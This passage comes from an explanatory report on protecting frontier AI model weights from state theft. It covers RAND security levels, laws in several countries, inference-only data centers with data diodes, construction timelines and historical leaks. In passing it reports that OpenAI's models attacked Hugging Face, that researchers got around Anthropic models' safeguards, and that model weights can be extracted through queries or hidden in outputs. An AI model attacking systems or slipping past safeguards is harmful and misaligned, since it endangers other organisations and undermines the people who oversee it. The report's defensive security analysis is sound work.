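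The closest thing to a federal security standard comes from the 2026 defense authorization act, which Trump signed in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must address theft, tampering and insider threats, and the Pentagon can enforce it through its contracts. But a developer that kept an automated researcher for its own use might not be selling that model to the Pentagon.

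Congress is still working on the 2027 act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October.

Other bills mostly address misuse or loss of control, not theft:

- The American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.
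- A bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported.
- After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing AI models to a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, covered the effort in August.

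The containment rules could help most against theft, because some of their limits also hinder spies. None of these bills was law in early December.

NIST's work for ordinary users of AI starts from a much lower level of security than SL4 or SL5. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organization already meets NIST's "moderate" security baseline. RAND's benchmark for SL4 is based on the "high" baseline, and SL5 goes well beyond that.

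State law gives developers little reason to spend more on security. California law requires companies to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A three-month delay to a 100-megawatt data center costs 178 times as much. The law may still help by putting a company's promises on record.

### Britain, the European Union and China

The clearest legal duty is in the European Union, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. To show that they comply, companies can follow a July 2025 code of practice, under which they should plan for insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. The explicit minimum is therefore close to SL3, well short of SL5.

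Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Such a penalty could change a developer's decision. However, the duty applies to models placed on the European market, so an American developer might avoid it by using an automated researcher only internally.

Britain relies more on advice and criminal law. Its 2025 code of practice for AI cybersecurity is voluntary. Under the National Security Act of 2023, someone who obtains trade secrets for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 14 years, which may deter employees in Britain but not hackers working from China. In 2024, Britain and South Korea also secured legally non-binding promises from 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders.

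China requires companies to sort their networks into five security grades and meet the rules for each, with regular reviews at the higher grades. The scheme covers networks in general and has no specific rules for model weights. The Chinese state also has broad legal powers to demand companies' cooperation on security, so it could probably impose strict vetting or isolation faster than Washington could. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best-known models, so they have less to protect.

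### Who would control the protected model?

A government that helps protect an automated researcher could end up controlling it. Leaders who want to abuse their power usually need many officials, soldiers and technicians to cooperate, and some may refuse. A government with thousands of copies of a highly capable AI could conduct surveillance, hacking and propaganda with far fewer people. SL5's secrecy would make abuse harder to expose because few people would know how anyone used the model. If the work was classified, a whistleblower could also go to prison.

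The US government has already used security powers to decide who may use AI models. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before it could transfer its Mythos and Fable models abroad or to foreign citizens, including those it employed in the United States. Mills reports that Anthropic responded by shutting off both models worldwide. Two weeks later, the department exempted about 100 companies and federal agencies from the requirement for one of the models, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely.

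On June 26, OpenAI also said it was limiting a new model's release at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government had a plausible reason in Anthropic's case, because researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. But an administration that can choose a model's customers without a vote in Congress could also use that power to reward friends and punish critics.

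Government custody doesn't guarantee secrecy either. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The following year, the WannaCry attack used one of them and disrupted British hospitals. A single government site holding several companies' best models would be an even more attractive target.

The main reply is that keeping the government out wouldn't spread power evenly. Weak security gives the models to the states best at stealing them, including some with few limits on what their leaders may do. If security were strong but under private control, a few unelected executives would control an automated researcher. OpenAI's own blueprint says decisions about the pace of AI shouldn't be left to any one company.

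Security can also make it harder for a chief executive or an official to secretly retrain the model to serve them, if nobody can change the weights alone and every change leaves a record. This works only if the people who approve changes can safely refuse, so two employees who report to the same chief executive are a weak check on that executive.

The power the government gains depends on the kind of help it gives. Threat briefings and faster permits require little control over a model, while a government-owned site could give officials physical possession of it. A developer could accept briefings, clearances and red teams but keep the weights in its own building.

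For the most sensitive operations, engineers could split a cryptographic key among the company, a government inspector and a court-appointed guardian, so that using it would require any two of the three. A determined president might still replace the inspector and pressure the guardian, but that would take longer and attract more attention than giving an order to one agency.

Even limited government help can create dependence. A company that needs the NSA to test its defenses and the government to give its staff security clearances would find it hard to refuse other government requests. Congress could reduce this risk by deciding, before companies depend on the help, what agencies may ask for in return and who outside the executive branch will be told about those requests.

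## How soon could it be done?

Most published dates for SL5 fall in 2028 or 2029, but they don't all describe the same achievement. RAND (2024) gave five years as an example of how long it might take to develop and install defenses against the most capable attackers. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) set a goal of three years. Nevo's essay and the SL5 Standard give two more estimates.

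| Source | Time given | What would be ready | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, May 2024 | Five years, so about 2029 | Working defenses against top-priority state operations | Developers start soon |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Three years, so by mid-2028 | The option for US developers to switch to SL5 | Industry and government work together |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years, so 2027 or 2028 | The tools for SL5 | The White House coordinates a national sprint |
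| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | 2028 or 2029, plus up to six months to switch | The option to switch | Work on the slowest items starts at once |

RAND did not calculate its five-year figure. Ladish repeated it in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* but said he didn't know enough to judge it and would love to see someone prove it wrong.

RAND also estimated in 2024 that developers could take most of its urgent first steps within about a year if they made them a priority. These included gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, letting fewer people read the weights and hiring skilled outside testers. Two and a half years later, the Financial Times' sources still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The companies may have skipped some steps, or the steps may have achieved less than RAND hoped. Either way, an estimate of what a company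 could do in a year is weak evidence of when it will do it.

Thiergart thought the infrastructure work needed to happen within one to two years and that the effort was "probably about three years late." Her schedule left no time to move the supply chain to the United States or to rely only on American citizens, so other protections would have to compensate. She also considered government clearances too slow for the AI industry. Ten months later, she and her coauthors set a target of 2028 or 2029, which could be up to a year and a half later than her original goal.

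Nevo's estimate of two to three years depends most on the federal government. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the Pentagon, the NSA, the Commerce and Energy Departments and other agencies. The executive order of June 2026 did not set up such a program, so the two to three years have arguably not begun. If the work began in January 2027, it would finish between January 2029 and January 2030.

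That these dates agree is weak evidence, because the people behind them work closely together. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study, the SL5 Task Force takes its definition of SL5 from that study, and Thiergart helped set both of the task force's targets. The targets also don't imply that security will come in time, since the Institute for Security and Technology itself expects automated AI research to arrive first by default.

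### A site that only runs models

In 2024 RAND called SL5 impossible for the time being, but in August 2026 it said developers could build an SL5 data center with proven technology if the site only did inference, which means running finished models to get answers. RAND considers the design feasible because it gives up much of what makes an ordinary data center useful.

The site consists of separate parts that can exchange only certain messages. In a simple version, one part would receive requests, another would hold the weights and run the model, and a third would release the answers. An attacker who took over the first part still couldn't read the weights.

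One-way links called data diodes carry the messages. A common type is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no light can travel back. A spy who sends malicious code in through such a link gets no reply through it, which is a serious handicap because hackers usually work by trial and error. The lack of replies also inconveniences honest users, who can't tell whether a message arrived and have to include extra data for correcting errors.

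A diode controls which way data flows but not how much. The model's answers still have to leave the site, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. The site therefore also needs a cap on outgoing data and strict rules for what may pass. RAND wants formal proofs for the rules that govern messages between the parts. A proof could show, for example, that the exit never releases a message above a certain length, but not that a permitted message contains no hidden data.

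Comer and Young (2026) arrived at similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Steve Comer works at RAND, and William Young is a consultant in security engineering. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent instead of a list of attacks, wrote down every step in running an AI data center, and cut the steps and features the data center could do without. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking in the usual sense, few deliveries and a minimal staff on site. The site is available only intermittently, so users have to accept delays.

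Comer and Young's approach differs from the usual one of adding controls to a general-purpose data center, which they think has "limited upside." At least one commercial project seems closer to the usual approach. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos planned a classified cloud for training and running models. It would use the technology CoreWeave rents to commercial developers, rebuilt to meet the rules for classified work. The plan suggests government demand for isolated AI systems, but if Comer and Young are right, such a cloud will have trouble reaching SL5.

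The kind of inference site RAND describes can't replace a developer's main data centers, because a site with fixed software and little outside contact doesn't suit training. Training constantly changes the weights, takes in huge amounts of data and runs code that researchers keep revising.

The site also could not serve the public freely. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody could extract its weights. He compared this with cryptography, where decades of trial and error have shown that a device can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. AI systems have no such record, and researchers have already recovered part of one of OpenAI's models just by sending it queries.

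The design would still be enough for some users. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence analyst who wants a model to study a set of documents may not mind waiting an hour for the answer or using the same software for a year. The site could also house a finished automated researcher that only plans experiments. But the developer would have to train that researcher's successor elsewhere, and much of an automated researcher's value comes from better successors.

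Training elsewhere also gives a thief an earlier opportunity. Suppose a model spends four months in training at a site where the chance of theft is 5 percent a month, then a year at a secure site where it is 0.5 percent a month. The total chance of theft is about 23 percent, compared with 56 percent if the model stays at the first site for all 16 months. Most of that 23 percent comes from the training period, though the real share would depend on how useful a half-trained copy is to the thief.

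RAND's claim that proven technology is enough applies only to the individual components. RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes next, and testers would still have to find out whether the components work together against a skilled attacker.

### Is SL4 a useful halfway point?

A developer that can't reach SL5 in time could aim for SL4, which should stop most of a leading state's routine operations. Ladish described SL4 as possibly enough for a company that is "number 400" on China's list of priorities. He thought commercial incentives might get some companies to SL4 but not to SL5, which he guessed would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. In Thiergart's view, SL5 requires coordination between industry and government, while SL4 and lower levels don't.

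RAND estimates that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 routine attacks a year, so stopping them matters a lot, even if a developer can't stop the most determined attack. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose five routine attacks target the same developer in a year, and each has a 20 percent chance of success against its present defenses. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. If SL4 cuts the chance for each attack to 3 percent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 14 percent.

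But, as Brass pointed out, SL4 isn't designed to withstand a top-priority operation, and an automated researcher wouldn't stay at number 400 on a state's list of targets. To steal one, a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations, and could do less against other targets. A government that expects the model to decide a military contest is likely to accept that.

SL4 also makes a good first stage because much of the work carries over to SL5, which requires the same separate system for the weights, hardware limits and experienced security team. Money spent on fortifying a rented hall would be harder to recover if the company later moved its best model elsewhere.

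RAND generally advises developers to finish one level before investing in the next, since each costs far more than the last. But it advises an organization that has to climb several levels within a few years to identify the advanced measures that take longest and start them alongside the basic ones. Such a developer could order the SL5 building now while its security team works toward SL4 at an existing site.

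### A critical path

When tasks run in parallel, the slowest one sets the date. A developer can vet staff and order chips while builders pour concrete, but it can't test the whole system until everything is in place. The date is

ready = start + slowest task + testing + switch-over

where the switch-over is the time needed to move the model and its users into the new system. The table applies this to four projects, with all durations in months.

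| | SL4 at an existing site | SL5 site that only runs models | SL5 training site with current chips | SL5 training site with new chip features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and building | 9 | 15 | 21 | 21 |
| Hiring and vetting | 12 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Chips | 0 | 9 | 12 | 42 |
| Software and data gateways | 12 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Slowest task | 12 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| Testing and repairs | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
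| Switch-over | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 33 | 54 |
| Ready after a start in January 2027 | July 2028 | November 2028 | October 2029 | July 2031 |
| Ready after a start in January 2028 | July 2029 | November 2029 | October 2030 | July 2032 |

The table's inputs are illustrative. They include six months to design a training site and 15 to build it, the pace of OpenAI's site in Abilene. The 42 months for new chip features is the upper end of the range calculated earlier for a new design. Most of the other figures are guesses. A strict assessor might refuse to grant SL5 to the site with current chips, because that site relies on guards to protect the chips.

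Shortening a task brings the opening date forward only if that task is holding up the schedule. If the developer of the training site with current chips vetted its staff in six months instead of 12, the site would still open in October 2029. If it built the site six months faster, the site would open only three months earlier, because the software would then be the slowest task. Cutting three months from testing would bring the opening forward by the full three months. A manager who is running late will therefore be tempted to shorten the tests, which are the only way to find out whether the defenses work.

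Large projects with many parallel tasks also tend to finish late. If each of four independent tasks has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent. If construction took three years, about as long as the NSA's data center in Utah took, even the site with current chips would not be ready until July 2031.

The dates could also be too pessimistic. Companies may have quietly started some of this work, and the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes. AI agents could shorten the 18 months for software, though that would bring the date forward only if construction also went faster. A developer that has a suitable hall being built today might save a year.

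### Would security come before automated research?

Thiergart and colleagues cite two developers' expectations. OpenAI has announced that it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has given March 2028 as the goal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor without human help. That would be between March 2027 and March 2028, counting from the standard's publication in March 2026.

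If an automated researcher arrives in March 2028, every project in the table would finish too late, even if it started in January 2027. SL4 would be four months late, the site that only runs models would be eight months late, and the training site with current chips would be 19 months late. Starting in January 2028 would add a year to each delay. If the developers' dates are right, a company that wants SL5 from the first day would have to delay building or finishing the model.

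Those dates may well prove too early. Company leaders have reason to sound confident to investors and recruits, and a model that can do most of a researcher's tasks may still lack an ability that the research requires. Other experts have expected a much longer wait. In a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. That is a harder test than automating AI research, though. The forecast is also old for this field, and its 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

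An early start is valuable even if a developer hasn't settled this dispute. Suppose it thinks an automated researcher is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2028 to the end of 2035. A training site that is ready in October 2029 would then have a 78 percent chance of being ready before the researcher arrives. Each year of delay lowers that chance by about 12 percentage points, so starting a year later reduces it to 66 percent. For the site with new chip features, a one-year delay reduces the chance from 56 to 44 percent. Delay would be harmless only if the developer somehow knew that the researcher would arrive late in the period.

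Security that arrives late still has some value, because stolen copies go out of date. A state that stole the first automated researcher in 2028 would keep its copy, but a developer with a secure training site by late 2029 could protect later models.

### Can any company hold out for two years?

All these dates assume that SL5 is achievable, which some of the experts RAND interviewed doubted. Completing every item in the benchmark wouldn't resolve that doubt, because these experts expect that even the full benchmark would fall short of SL5.

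Optimists and doubters need a clear standard for judging whether weights are protected. One proposed test requires an 80 to 90 percent chance that an attack fails to get the weights within two years, even if it is among the attacking state's top three cyber priorities that year. The wording "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" is too vague, because almost any claim can be made to sound plausible.

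An 80 to 90 percent chance of holding out for two years is a stricter standard than Dean's test for AI 2027, which is a 95 percent chance of holding out for two months. If the risk stays constant, 95 percent over two months amounts to only 54 percent over two years. To reach 80 to 90 percent, a developer would need about 98 to 99 percent in each two-month period. The risk probably rises during a long operation, since spies recruit more people and gain more access.

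One reason for doubt is that the weights are in use. A working model needs electricity, repairs, new data and people who read its answers, so it is harder to protect than a file on a disk in a sealed vault. A spy service can attack through any of these, and one with a thousand people and several years can try them all. RAND's list of 38 attack methods may also omit some that professional spies use, and a company that enforced its rules perfectly would still be vulnerable to any method the rules overlooked.

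Companies may also weaken the protections when they adopt them. A company may ask for protection against the best spies in the world, refuse the most painful requirements, and install a milder substitute that it calls equivalent. Isolation and supplier restrictions are obvious requirements to water down. Even RAND's SL5 benchmark includes "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network," which is a contradiction if read literally. The network may need a small, carefully guarded opening, but people under deadline pressure tend to widen such openings.

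A skeptic could conclude that strong enough security would shut a developer down and leave the lead to a competitor that ignored the problem. In that case, it would make more sense to prepare for a theft than to promise to prevent one. For example, governments could strengthen power grids and hospitals against attacks that use a stolen model, and developers could avoid building models whose theft would be catastrophic.

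The best reply is that a defender can block some attacks outright instead of trying to detect them. A hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, would force spies to take a disk, compress the weights or change the device that enforces the limit, leaving the defender fewer things to guard. Nevo also told AI Frontiers that SL5's rules would affect only small groups, since most of a developer's staff don't need to read the full model's weights. If that holds in practice, a developer could adopt SL5 without shutting down. However, the SL5 Standard's rule for workstations could bring many more people under strict vetting.

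Small groups and narrow exits make a developer more likely to succeed, but no developer could show that it had an 80 percent chance of stopping an attack without a long series of tests. If government testers attacked the site every quarter, as Nevo proposes, and failed all eight times in two years, their true success rate could still be as high as about 31 percent by the usual statistical standard. Ruling out a 20 percent success rate would take 14 straight failures, or three and a half years of quarterly tests. A real attacker could also spend years on one operation, far longer than the testers would have. A developer that opened its site in late 2029 would still be gathering evidence in 2033, though partial tests of the building, the staff and the gateways could reveal serious flaws much earlier.

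### Secret programs that leaked and secret programs that held

Governments have had mixed results keeping valuable secrets from determined rivals. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, and the FBI checked their backgrounds. Soviet intelligence still had sources inside Los Alamos within two years of its opening.

Britain did better with Ultra, the intelligence it got from reading coded German messages in the Second World War. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the main site, by early 1945. German officers investigated the security of their codes several times but kept using them until the end of the war. However, John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union. Britain thus kept the secret from one capable state for years but not from another, largely because only the Soviet Union had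 recruited an insider.

A single person can also betray a secret after leaving the organization that holds it. In the 1970s, American submarines attached recording devices to a Soviet military cable on the seabed. Ronald Pelton, who had left the NSA with money problems, told the Soviets about the operation from memory in 1980. They paid him about $35,000.

Supply chains have caused failures too. Ladish used the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone he valued at more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers targeted the less secure of its many contractors and used that access to reach others. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the plane, roughly the size of a frontier model, but had not reached the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no connection to the internet. The case supports both sides, because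 it shows that thieves can take terabytes without being stopped and that isolation can protect the most sensitive data.

Spy agencies have lost their own tools in the same way. RAND describes a flaw called EpMe that the NSA had found and kept secret. A Chinese hacking group got hold of it and used it for at least four years before anyone found out. According to Ladish, the 2015 theft of US personnel records exposed CIA officers even though the CIA kept their files in a separate database. Some of the officers posed as diplomats, and their absence from records that should have included them gave them away. The CIA had to withdraw people from several countries.

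Some small secrets have been kept for a long time. Since 2010, a few hardened devices have held the master key that protects the internet's domain name system. Its keepers use it in scheduled ceremonies about four times a year, and nobody is publicly known to have stolen it. The idea behind RAND's inference site is similar, with fixed equipment, few people and rare, well-defined operations. A model that answers thousands of questions a day is harder to protect than a short key, although its size makes it harder to carry away.

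The historical record is biased in both directions. The public hears about famous leaks but may never learn of programs that kept their secrets. Other programs seem to have kept their secrets only because nobody has noticed the theft. Ladish pointed out that most targets on the NSA's leaked lists had never appeared in public reports of attacks. Still, none of these cases gives much reason to expect a large, busy organization to keep a state's top target safe for many years. However, a developer needs to protect each model for only a year or two, and it can limit outgoing data, a defense that would not have stopped Pelton.

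Britain's signals intelligence agency kept another kind of secret almost perfectly. Between 1970 and 1974, three of its employees invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The agency did not reveal this until 1997, but researchers in the United States had independently worked out the same ideas and published them in 1976 and 1977.
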